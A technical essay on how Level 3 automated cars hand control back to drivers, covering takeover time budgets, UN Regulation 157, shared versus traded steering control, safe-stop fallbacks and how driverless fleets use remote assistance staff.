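Even a conscious input can be a bad one. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), a study of reminders that combine smells with sounds, cites several experiments in which faster responses were associated with smaller safety margins, abrupt braking or large sideways movements. The study's participants sat through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving before the takeover request, because long periods of inactivity can make drivers sleepy. In many earlier experiments, the request came much sooner, when the driver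 was still fresh.

A more useful measure includes the time left after the driver takes control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, call this remaining time the takeover buffer. They put 57 drivers in a simulated car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour on a two-lane motorway. Each driver performed a memory task on a screen until the car requested a takeover, seven seconds before it would reach a crash in its lane. The driver then had to change lanes to pass the crash. Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of memory-task difficulty.

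No driver crashed, but in heavier traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt less satisfied with their performance. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Results were best when five to six seconds remained after the driver's first conscious input.

Liang and colleagues recommend a buffer of about that length, but their experiment does not show that a longer buffer causes better driving. Every driver had the same seven seconds, so a six-second buffer means only that the driver responded in one second. Drivers who responded quickly may have done better because they were more alert or more skilled. The experiment also could not show the effect of buffers longer than seven seconds. To find out, researchers would have to vary the time budget at random and compare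 drivers who respond equally fast.

### How much time to give

Studies that do vary the budget disagree about the best length. The review lists recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds, based on different speeds, tasks and definitions of success. One of the experiments it lists, by Wu and others (2024), shows how drivers use extra time:

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
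| 3 seconds | 2.07 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 2.98 seconds | 4.02 seconds |
| 11 seconds | 3.47 seconds | 7.53 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 3.08 seconds | 11.92 seconds |

Drivers used about a second more when the time budget rose from three seconds to seven, and hardly any more when it rose further. This left most of the added time for understanding the traffic and choosing a manoeuvre. Wu and others recommended the longest budget they tested.

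A request that comes long before anything looks wrong can also fail, because the driver may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Preferences vary too. In another study in the review, older people preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15.

Liang and colleagues propose to adapt the time budget to the driver. The car predicts the takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is more. They took these buffers from their participants' stated preferences. On average, the resulting budgets were 13 per cent closer to what the same participants had asked for than a fixed budget of seven seconds was. The gain is modest, and no driver in their experiments has yet experienced the adapted budgets.

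The rule also has a flaw at the three-second boundary. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets a budget of 9.35 seconds, while a slower driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. Another formula in the same paper avoids this jump by setting the preferred budget at 0.86 times the takeover time plus 6.14 seconds, which gives these two drivers 8.72 and 8.81 seconds. A designer who wants an adaptive budget should start with that formula and use a cautious prediction of the takeover time rather than an average one.

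At the edge of the city, the car can avoid much of this difficulty by warning the driver in two stages. A notice two kilometres before the end of the motorway gives the driver 55 seconds at 130 kilometres per hour to finish a message and put the phone away. The car can then ask the driver to take over when the driver has to act. Because the notice does not demand immediate action, it is less likely to seem like a false alarm.

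### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 sets approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 features. It originally covered speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130. The regulation calls the request to take over a "transition demand" and sets these main rules for its timing:

- Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must make the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver does not respond.
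- After an unplanned event, it must make the demand as soon as it detects the event.
- Within four seconds, it must escalate the demand and add a signal that the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary.
- It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand begins before it starts the stopping manoeuvre, unless it has a severe fault, in which case it may start at once.

The car keeps driving during those ten seconds, although it may slow down. The regulation therefore requires the car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver, while T6 allows the task to last at most ten seconds. A car that stops waiting at exactly ten seconds satisfies both.

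For a planned event, the car must allow for its stopping distance as well as the distance it travels during the wait. A car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs another 326 metres to stop from 130 kilometres per hour, so it has to make the demand at least 687 metres before the motorway ends. From 60 kilometres per hour, the total is 236 metres.

Ten seconds is reasonable for most drivers but not generous. Under Liang and colleagues' rule, the phone user with a predicted time of 4.2 seconds would get 9.5 seconds. Among older drivers who had been reading, the slowest 5 per cent need more than 7.8 seconds to respond and would get at least 13.1. These drivers can still take over during the stopping manoeuvre. A late response at a planned boundary therefore usually means an unnecessary slowdown, but the consequences may be worse after a sudden failure.

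The first Level 3 cars worked mainly in slow traffic. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan from 2021, Mercedes-Benz introduced its Drive Pilot feature in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. Liang and colleagues report that Mercedes-Benz gave its drivers ten seconds to take over. In a traffic jam at 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels less than half as far in that time as it would at 130, and stopping in the lane is much less dangerous because the surrounding traffic is slow too.

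### Urgent takeovers

When a sensor fails, as in T7, the car cannot warn the driver two kilometres in advance. Drivers respond faster in urgent situations. For a driver performing a visual task on a fixed screen, Zhang and colleagues' equation predicts a response time of 2.15 seconds when urgency is high and 3.43 seconds when it is low. However, several of the studies they reviewed found that hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously hard.

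The car can give the driver more time by braking as it asks them to take over. Suppose it is travelling at 130 kilometres per hour when it detects an obstacle 200 metres ahead. If it holds its speed, the driver has 5.5 seconds. If it brakes immediately at 3 metres per second squared, the driver has 8.6 seconds, and if the driver still does nothing, the car hits the obstacle at 37 kilometres per hour instead of 130. Braking also alerts the driver, who can feel the car slowing.

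This works only if the car can determine from its remaining sensors that braking is safe. Liang and colleagues restrict their adaptive budgets to situations that are not time-critical, and say that when another car suddenly cuts in, the system should immediately request a takeover or take evasive action. A Level 3 car with only one or two seconds to react can realistically only take evasive action, because its fallback-ready user is entitled to be looking elsewhere. A driver who is required to supervise has a better chance of taking over in time, but only if they are paying attention.

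### Confusion about who is driving

A takeover can fail even when the driver responds in time, because the driver may be mistaken about whether the car has released control. A driver who takes the wheel too early may end up fighting the automated steering, and one who doesn't notice that the car has released control leaves it with nobody driving.

T6 is prone to the second error. The driver confirms by moving the steering wheel or pressing the brake, which Gil and colleagues class as needing only slight attention, so someone who knocks the wheel while reaching for a bag could confirm by accident. The car then announces the transfer with text on the dashboard, the weakest signal it has, and then beeps. The precondition gives some protection, because the car must also detect hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, but a driver can briefly do both without intending to drive.

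Requiring a button press would make accidental overrides less likely, but it would also slow down a driver who has to swerve. Regulation 157 instead requires a steering threshold that prevents unintentional overrides. A designer can also treat accidental and deliberate steering differently. The car should obey a firm steering movement at once, since the driver may be avoiding a hazard. It should then keep its automation ready until the driver has held the wheel and watched the road for, say, another second, and announce the new mode with speech or a distinctive sound. T1 uses only text to announce that the car has started driving, which is also too discreet for such an important change.

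Aviation has a stronger form of confirmation, in which the pilot repeats the instruction to the controller. *A References Architecture for Human Cyber Physical Systems, Part II* (Bengler, Damm and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simulated Boeing 727 flight in which an air traffic controller told the crew to change to another radio frequency. The captain should have repeated the number but did not. The first officer saw that the captain looked puzzled and supplied the number. The captain then read it back, about nine seconds after the controller began to speak.

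Reading an instruction back shows whether the listener has understood it, which moving a steering wheel does not. But a nine-second readback would use up nearly all of a ten-second takeover, and most cars have no equivalent of a first officer. A car has to use the driver's actions, such as checking the mirror before changing lanes, as evidence of understanding, and keep its emergency braking active in case the driver has missed something.

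The display should show who is driving and how much time is left to take over, because under the British scheme a person can become legally responsible before touching the wheel.

### Which messages help

The best-supported advice is not to rely on a visual message alone. A driver looking at a phone can miss it, whereas sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking, and vibration works even if they are listening to something else. The size of the benefit is less certain. Zhang and colleagues' average of 1.41 seconds comes from a handful of studies, and an experiment by Yoon and others (2019), which the review cites, found a much smaller difference. Drivers on a phone call took an average of 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual request, 2.32 to a sound and 2.11 to both together. Adding vibration to both did not help, and the average was 2.22 seconds.

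Zhang and colleagues found that vibration speeds up takeovers about as much as sound does, so it may suit more than minor messages. Gil and colleagues' 2020 paper cites earlier work suggesting that vibration does not interrupt other activities, but its effect probably depends on its strength and pattern. A car could therefore use a light pulse for a notice and a strong, repeated one for a takeover.

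Signals that show where the hazard is did not shorten takeover times, but they may still improve what the driver does next. Zhang and colleagues suggest that manufacturers would gain more from training drivers and keeping devices out of their hands than from inventing new alerts. Their figures support this, since practice shortened takeover times by a second and handheld devices lengthened them by 1.33 seconds, while most differences between combined signals were a few tenths of a second. A mounted screen that the car can switch off would address the problem of handheld devices.

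Explanations are harder to fit in. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys possible uses of large language models in systems that a person supervises, including turning logs and decision models into explanations. In a car, these could tell the driver why it is slowing down or what it expects to happen next. The proposals are for self-adaptive systems in general, so a manufacturer would still have to show that the explanations help drivers take over.

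Language models are of limited use during the takeover itself because explanations take time. At 150 words a minute, a 20-word explanation takes eight seconds to speak. Bengler and colleagues stress that pilots can work together quickly because they use an agreed vocabulary, which suggests that an urgent request should use the same few words every time. A language model would be more useful before the request, for example to answer a driver who asks why the car will need help in two kilometres, or afterwards, to explain what went wrong.

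### Whether to build Level 3 at all

Part of the argument for Level 3 is that it frees the driver from supervising a car that rarely needs help, a task people do badly. A fallback-ready user can read or work instead. Level 3 also makes the manufacturer design for inattention rather than forbid it, so the car has to handle sudden hazards itself, request help in good time and stop if nobody responds. The experiments give this approach some support. Typical takeover times are well under ten seconds, and all 57 drivers in Liang and colleagues' study avoided the crash when given only seven.

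Critics reply that Level 3 drivers must do the most when they are least prepared. John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that the company had abandoned a feature that relied on drivers to take over. In tests several years earlier, employees had napped, put on make-up and used their phones at motorway speeds. Krafcik said they found it hard to take control because they had lost awareness of their surroundings. Waymo decided to build cars that did not need a driver.

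Simulator results do not resolve this objection, because participants know the experiment is about takeovers, and Liang and colleagues made each request within a minute of the car starting to drive. An owner may get a request after two uneventful hours or two uneventful years. Training and driver monitoring can reduce the problem, but drivers who must keep proving to a monitor that they are ready lose some of the freedom that makes Level 3 attractive.

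There is also an engineering argument for skipping Level 3. A Level 3 car needs a safe response when the driver does not take over, and the better that response is, the less the car depends on the driver. A car that can reliably leave the motorway and park is close to Level 4 within the same operational design domain. If it can only stop in its lane, its safety depends heavily on drivers responding, and at 130 kilometres per hour some of them will respond too late.

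The case for Level 3 is therefore strongest in traffic jams and at boundaries that the map shows in advance, where the car can give ample notice and a driver's failure to respond usually causes delay rather than deaths. It is weakest for unplanned failures at high speed. Before offering Level 3 on a fast motorway, a manufacturer should show that without the driver's help the car can reach a safer place than a live lane, and then treat the takeover as a way to continue the trip.

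## Steering together instead of swapping control

The difficulties of a takeover are concentrated in the few seconds when control passes between the driver and the car. Shared control avoids this handover because the person and the machine act on the car at the same time. Researchers call the older arrangement, in which control passes back and forth, traded control. The choice between the two is unsettled. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink draw on ten years of debating it with each other in class.

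### Two parties on one wheel

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel while the driver holds it. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) defines this as an arrangement in which the driver and the motor both apply force to the wheel, and the wheel's position remains the direct input to the car. The driver can therefore feel which way the motor is pushing and what the car will do.

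The motor usually acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the software's target angle. Suppose it applies 0.5 newton metres of torque for every degree between the wheel's angle and the target. If the target is 2 degrees right and the driver wants to steer 4 degrees left, the driver has to apply 3 newton metres against the motor, ignoring the force from the tyres.

Abbink and colleagues call the strength of this pull the level of haptic authority. A stiffer spring gives more help in keeping the car on its line but is harder for the driver to overpower. They found that most designers seem to set the level by trial and error. The driver can also shift the balance at any moment by tensing the arms to resist or relaxing them to give way.

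### Mixing two commands

In blended control, software reads the person's command and the machine's command and sends the car a mixture:

u = a·u_person + (1 − a)·u_machine

Here u is the command the car receives, and a is the person's share of control, between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the person has full control, and at a = 0 the machine does. If a can only be 0 or 1, the formula describes traded control.

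According to *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Theory and Applications* (2020), blending suits cars with steer-by-wire, which have no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Abbink and colleagues object that blending hides the machine's contribution from the driver. The same movement of the steering wheel also turns the car by different amounts at different times, which makes the car's response harder to learn.

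The hard part is choosing a. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) simply fixes it at 0.5. *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018), which also concerns a mobile robot, computes it from the distance to the goal, d, and the disagreement between the two commands, Δ:

a = max(0, 1 − d/d₀) × max(0, 1 − (Δ/Δ₀)²)

The constants d₀ and Δ₀ are the limits on d and Δ beyond which the person has no influence. When both d and Δ are at half their limits, a is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. This rule would be dangerous in a car. A driver who swerves to avoid a child the sensors have missed would lose influence because their steering differs sharply from the machine's, just when they have information the machine lacks.

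Other designs use signals more relevant to driving. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, adjusted the motor's authority to the time left before the car crosses a lane line. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control*, tested a version that adapts to the activity of the driver's forearm muscles.

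### When the average hits the obstacle

Suppose something is blocking the lane. The driver steers 4 degrees left to pass it, the machine steers 2 degrees right, and either plan would work. With equal weights, the car receives

u = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1 degree left,

which is neither plan and may take the car into the obstacle.

Adjusting the weights does not fix this. If the car needs to steer at least 3 degrees left or 1.5 degrees right to get past, a must be at least 0.83 or at most 0.08. Any value in between causes a crash. At a = 0.33, for example, the car goes straight ahead. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, attributes the problem to the formula's assumption that each party has only one possible plan.

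Haptic sharing can fail in the same way. If the driver's arms also act like a spring, the wheel settles at the angle the blending formula gives, where *a* is the arms' share of the total stiffness. To turn the wheel 3 degrees left, the driver's arms would have to be five times as stiff as the motor, or the driver would have to aim further left. The advantage over blending is that the driver feels the opposing pull and may have time to push harder.

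### Choosing one plan

The most direct approach is to choose the manoeuvre before combining the driver's and the automation's steering inputs. *Shared Steering Control for Lane Keeping and Obstacle Avoidance* first plans a collision-free path, then divides steering authority between the two according to the assessed risk.

Trautman's method compares combinations of what the driver, the machine and the surroundings might do, and picks the most probable one. In a simplified example, suppose the machine rates the right-hand route at 0.6 and the left-hand one at 0.4, and infers from the steering that the driver has a 0.9 chance of wanting to go left. The products are 0.36 for left and 0.06 for right, so the car goes left, even though the machine alone would have gone right. The path into the obstacle scores zero. The quality of the result depends on how accurate those probabilities are, and Trautman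 supports the method with proofs and thought experiments rather than tests on drivers.

Another remedy is to let either the person or the machine override the other, but both choices can fail. Trautman describes a driver who looks up from a book, wrongly believes the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. A car that yields to any firm movement would follow the mistake. A car that ignores unsafe commands would not, but the same safeguard blocks a person who knows something the sensors do not. In Trautman's example, the operator of a robot in a crowded hallway hears that a lift is coming and steers towards people who are about to move out of the way. The safeguard rejects the command, and the robot gets stuck in the crowd.

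The machine can also leave the steering to the driver until a crash is otherwise unavoidable. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) calls this "minimal intervention". The driver stays in charge nearly all the time but feels no warning through the steering wheel before the machine acts.

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared an intervention-only system with two alternatives. Eleven people steered a simulated vehicle at 36 kilometres per hour past ten obstacles per run. The driver could not see two of the obstacles, and the software could not detect another two.

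| Scheme | Hits when both could detect the obstacle (of 198) | Hits when only the car could (of 66) | Hits when only the driver could (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic sharing | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Car steers, driver takes over with a button | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Driver steers, car intervenes | 3 | 19 | 0 |

The 19 hits are the clearest result. Drivers often held on to the wheel and resisted the car's steering when it tried to avoid something they could not see. The overall differences between the schemes were not statistically significant, so the table is weak evidence that haptic sharing works better than a button. It is better evidence that a car should not suddenly take the wheel from a driver who sees no reason for it.

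A person and the software steering together also did not always do better than either alone. Across the three schemes, the pairs hit nine of the 594 obstacles that both could detect, although neither the people nor the software had hit any such obstacle when driving alone.

With steer-by-wire, the car could turn its road wheels without moving the steering wheel, so the driver and the automation would no longer struggle over it. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that returning control to the driver could then take longer. If the driver is holding 4 degrees left while the car steers 2 degrees right, an immediate return would jolt the steering by 6 degrees, so the software would have to bring the two angles together gradually.

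### Lane keeping, conflict and what happens when help stops

The benefits of shared control are clearest in lane keeping. Abbink and colleagues cite an experiment in which haptic help improved lane following by at least 30 per cent and reduced the demand on the driver's eyes by about 29 per cent.

Drivers also come to depend on the help. In a simulator, 32 people drove at 100 kilometres per hour with and without continuous guidance. Strong guidance cut their average distance from the lane centre from 23 centimetres to 14, and their workload rating fell from 35 to 24 out of 100. When the guidance stopped without warning just before a bend, their largest deviation from the lane centre averaged 68 centimetres, compared with 46 when they had been steering unaided. At that distance, a car 1.8 metres wide would still have been inside the 3.6-metre lane, and the drivers adapted quickly. Guidance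 that acted only when the car was about to stray more than half a metre caused no such after-effect, but it improved lane keeping less.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) examines a worse failure than a sudden stop, in which the automation keeps steering but in the wrong direction. In a simulator, 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour. On every automated run, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Each driver had four runs with haptic sharing and four with traded control, in which the automation stopped steering once the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque.

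With haptic sharing, drivers reacted sooner, used less peak force and had more time left before a collision than with traded control. The difference in reaction time was large, about 1.3 standard deviations, and the difference in time to collision was about a third of a standard deviation. However, the researchers detected the driver's reaction from a different signal in each mode, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time. Their version of traded control also lacked the warnings that a production car would give, and the drivers knew that the automation might steer them into a collision.

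Sharing control did not measurably reduce the conflict between the driver's force and the motor's. Drivers who met more conflict felt less understood by the car. The car followed a pre-recorded path and had no understanding of the driver, so a designer can make drivers feel better understood by tuning the motor alone. Such tuning calls for care, because a smooth wheel may lead drivers to trust the software more than they should.

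Evidence on long-term use is scarce, and the closest recent experiment is about training. In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) divided 48 people into three groups for 25 practice runs on a simulated racetrack, then tested them without help after a ten-minute break.

| Help during practice | Score before (of 100) | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 68 |
| Full, on every run | 39 | 63 |
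| Full at first, then gradually withdrawn | 50 | 87 |

The group given full help scored about 95 during practice but afterwards did no better than people who had taught themselves. At that setting the motor cancelled the driver's own force, so these people held the wheel but did not share control. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about giving the motor high authority, more than about sharing control in general. A manufacturer that wants owners to keep their skills could reduce the help from time to time, though nobody has shown that the racetrack result applies to years of ordinary driving.

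### Fridman's human-centred car

In *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Fridman (2018) applied the idea of a human and machine team to a whole car, a prototype built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He replaces the six levels of automation with two categories, shared autonomy and full autonomy. A fully autonomous car has to be exceptional at perceiving and planning, including in the rarest 1 per cent of cases. A car with shared autonomy only has to be good at those tasks, but it must be exceptional at sensing the driver and communicating with them.

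| Principle | What the prototype does |
|---|---|
| Shared autonomy | Leaves responsibility with the driver and reports its own confidence |
| Learn from data | Regularly retrains its neural networks on recent drives |
| Human sensing | Estimates the driver's glance, mental load and activity 30 times a second |
| Shared perception and control | Combines its views of the road and the driver into one estimate of risk |
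| Deep personalisation | Learns from this driver's steering and uses their name |
| Imperfect by design | Displays the scene as the software perceives it, with its uncertainty |
| System-level experience | Treats safety and enjoyment as properties of the whole car |

In this car, control passes between the driver and the system by voice command or by force on the wheel, so they share perception more than steering. A second steering network checks the main system. Disagreement between the two networks is a reason to involve the driver, which is better than averaging their outputs.

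The paper reports no study of how people drove the prototype, so its principles are supported only by argument. Personalisation is the most doubtful of them. A car that imitates its owner may learn to tailgate, and a regulator that has approved one car would have little assurance that another is safe after it has learned from a different driver.

Fridman bet that managing a person's trust and attention would be easier than solving driving completely. That looks like a poor bet for taxis, some of which now run without drivers. For privately owned cars, part of the programme has become normal practice. In 2018, Fridman found that almost all cars lacked driver sensing, and European rules now require it in new ones. The wider idea also survives in robotics, where *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) keeps the person as team leader.

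### When to share control and when to pass it

Shared control suits continuous tasks in which the driver and the car have roughly the same goal, such as keeping a lane at Level 2. It rules out hands-free driving, but a driver holding the wheel feels a wrong turn as it begins. Lane changes are harder because, as *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) notes, they impose strict limits in space and time. The car should detect which lane the driver intends to take before it adds any force, and the indicator is an obvious signal to use.

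A choice between separate options should not be blended, so one party has to decide. If the driver wants to take the motorway exit and the car is set to continue, the average of the two paths leads to the barrier between them.

Shared control also fails when the driver is not watching the road. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that steering guidance helps distracted drivers, but those drivers are still steering. A Level 3 user who is reading provides no steering input, so the machine drives alone regardless of the formula for combining inputs, and the user still has to regain control through a takeover. Steer-by-wire does not remove the need for a takeover, although it could soften the effect of a startled grab at the wheel.

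The two methods can work in sequence. In a thesis at the University of Leeds, Maggi found that steering help after a handover is extremely beneficial when the system starts the handover, because the driver is then poorly engaged, but inadvisable when the driver starts it, because the help may cause conflict. If the car starts a handover at the edge of the city, it could therefore keep guiding the wheel for a few seconds after the driver takes over and let the force fade.

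## When nobody on board takes over: safe stops and remote helpers

If nobody on board takes over, the car needs a fallback plan, which usually ends in a stop and may also involve a remote helper.

### Three triggers

In Gil and colleagues' design, the car starts its fallback plan if nobody present fits the profile, if it cannot bring about the precondition in time, or if an action breaks a constraint, for example because the driver never confirms the takeover. The car detects that there is no driver on board at the first check, with the rest of the motorway still ahead, but if a driver is present and never looks up, it detects this only when the ten seconds run out, with less road left. A failed action can also leave control half transferred, as when a driver confirms the takeover and then lets go of the wheel.

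Gil and colleagues treat a fallback plan as a separate task, which may or may not involve a person. A car with no driver on board could request help from someone in a control room, but that person may not answer. The last fallback has to be something the car can do alone with whatever equipment still works, however many people the designer adds.

### Where to stop

The fallback plan for T6 is to drive the car to a minimal risk condition, which leaves open where it should stop.

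| Place | What the car must still be able to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brake and follow the lane | Traffic behind runs into it |
| On the shoulder | Also see beside and behind itself, and change lanes | A collision on the way across, or a shoulder that is missing or occupied |
| A chosen place, such as a service area | Drive normally, perhaps for several kilometres | A further failure on the way |

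Suppose a car has stopped in a motorway lane and another approaches at 130 kilometres per hour. A driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 181 metres to stop. If that driver first sees the stopped car from 150 metres away, for instance over the crest of a hill, they have to swerve or hit it. The approaching car's automation may not help, since the automation in the two Fords that crashed in 2024 did not respond to stationary vehicles at high speed.

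The right place to stop depends on what has gone wrong. A car that can no longer detect traffic behind it should not cross two lanes to reach the shoulder. In T6, the car is working properly, but the motorway is ending and it has no driver. It should therefore be able to leave at an earlier exit or pull into a service area, provided those roads are within its operational design domain. A designer who specifies an in-lane stop for both cases exposes people to unnecessary danger in T6.

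UN Regulation 157 accepts an in-lane stop as a minimum. The car must slow down within its lane, aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared and switch on its hazard lights. Braking at that rate, a car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour stops in nine seconds and 163 metres. Since 2023, the regulation has also allowed suitably equipped cars to change lanes during the manoeuvre if this reduces the risk. The Council of the EU said the UN's vehicle forum might amend the regulation in June 2026, so a design team should check the current version.

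A stop can meet the definition of a minimal risk condition and still endanger others. California now requires manufacturers to report each "vehicle immobilization", in which a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue and needs a person to drive or retrieve it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the report must include how long the vehicle stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. These are also useful measures for designers, because a stop that is safe for the passengers may block an ambulance.

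### When the driver cannot drive

In T5, the emergency handover, the car takes control because the driver has fallen asleep or become ill. It cannot ask the driver to confirm this, because a driver who was able to answer would not need the car to take over. The best evidence that the driver is incapacitated is a lack of response, so the car should give increasingly strong warnings and take control only if the driver doesn't react to any of them.

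The monitor will sometimes be wrong, and an alert driver must then be able to take back control. But an unconscious driver can turn the wheel by slumping against it, or press the accelerator with a limp foot. An override in T5 should therefore require more than force on the wheel or pedal, for example a steering movement from a driver whose eyes are open and on the road.

A car may also have to make a safe stop where it cannot drive itself, because a person was driving until then. If the driver collapses in the city, a car designed to drive itself only on motorways cannot continue the journey, but it can hold its path, brake, switch on the hazard lights and call for help. From 50 kilometres per hour, braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 24 metres to stop. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, permits a function of this kind that steers the car of an unresponsive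 driver to a stop, on the shoulder if possible.

### A stopping manoeuvre that did harm

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi stopped but then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres), according to the California State Assembly. In a recall notice the following month, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi had tried to pull out of traffic to a safer place to stop.

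Pulling over after a collision is sensible if the car has scraped a van and is blocking a lane, but terrible if someone is under the car. The car should therefore pull over only once it has identified what it hit and where that person or object is now. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the street for a few minutes, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.1 per cent, and a car that has just misjudged the direction of the impact cannot be that certain.

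A remote helper could have looked through the cameras, but only if the car had waited. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo describes an alert that should reach a remote worker in about 100 milliseconds so that the worker can confirm a collision. But the car is designed to pull over "with or without this confirmation", and Waymo does not explain in the letter how the car first makes sure that nobody is underneath it.

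The California Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's permit to operate without a human driver after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained the permit, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

### Advice and remote driving

People outside the vehicle can take part in two ways. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* makes the same distinction and lets a remote assistant give the vehicle new goals or tell it to stop safely.

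| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| What the person controls | An answer, a suggested path or a new goal | Steering, brakes and accelerator |
| What avoids a collision | The car's software | Mainly the person |
| Effect of a late message | The car waits, or finds its own answer | The car moves on an outdated command |
| Tolerable delay | Often seconds, if the car can wait safely | A fraction of a second |

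In remote driving, the delay includes the time for the video to reach the person and for the command to return to the car. Motional, a driverless taxi developer, reports 300 milliseconds for the video and 80 for the command, although its remote staff only give advice rather than drive. During a total delay of 380 milliseconds, a car would travel 5.3 metres at 50 kilometres per hour and 1.7 metres at 16 kilometres per hour, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts.

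A network delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters when a remote helper is advising the car, because a helper at Waymo typically takes seconds to respond anyway. The greater risk is that the street changes while the helper is looking at it. In one case Waymo describes, a helper suggested a route, but the car waited before following it because a cyclist was about to enter the path.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance, in which a person advises the car without driving it, but treats delays above 300 milliseconds as a possible danger there too. That concern is justified only where the car needs the advice to avoid an immediate hazard, and a car that does should not be operating without a driver.

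The report's criticism about bad advice is better founded. All the companies said their cars would reject unsafe suggestions, but a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. A car can check with its own sensors whether a suggested path is clear. It is much less able to check a helper's answer about something it could not determine confidently itself. Where a wrong answer could hurt someone, a designer could require a second helper to agree, or have the car take the more cautious option whatever the helper says.

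### How the fleets use remote staff

Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, was one of seven companies that answered Senator Markey's questions. The table combines the companies' letters with the delays they reported to his office.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay | If help or the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
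| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 at worst | Not stated in its letter |
| Motional | Approve or suggest paths | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back | Moves to a safe position or stays in one |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive | Not disclosed | Not stated in its letter |
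| Waymo | Give advice | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) | Drives on to find a place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | Can pull over unaided |

Tesla is the exception among the seven because its staff can take direct control of a car. The car must be moving at no more than 2 miles per hour (3 kilometres per hour) when they take over, and they can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour). Tesla describes this as a way to move a car from a dangerous position without waiting for someone to arrive. Waymo states that it does not use remote driving, but it has a similar tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, to get it from a fast lane onto the shoulder. At that speed, a 20-metre move takes 22 seconds, which is a long time in live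 traffic but better than staying in the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

The companies also differ in when their cars request help. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl first, whereas Waymo's keep driving while they wait and usually resolve the question before the helper answers. Asking early saves time, but it also means helpers work on questions that the cars resolve themselves.

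None of the seven disclosed how often its vehicles request help, but Motional did disclose what the requests were about. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026, as the cars became better at driving around them. An improvement of that size probably also reduced the total number of requests, although the falling share alone does not show this.

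Waymo has published the clearest staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles (*Advice, not control*, 2026). According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

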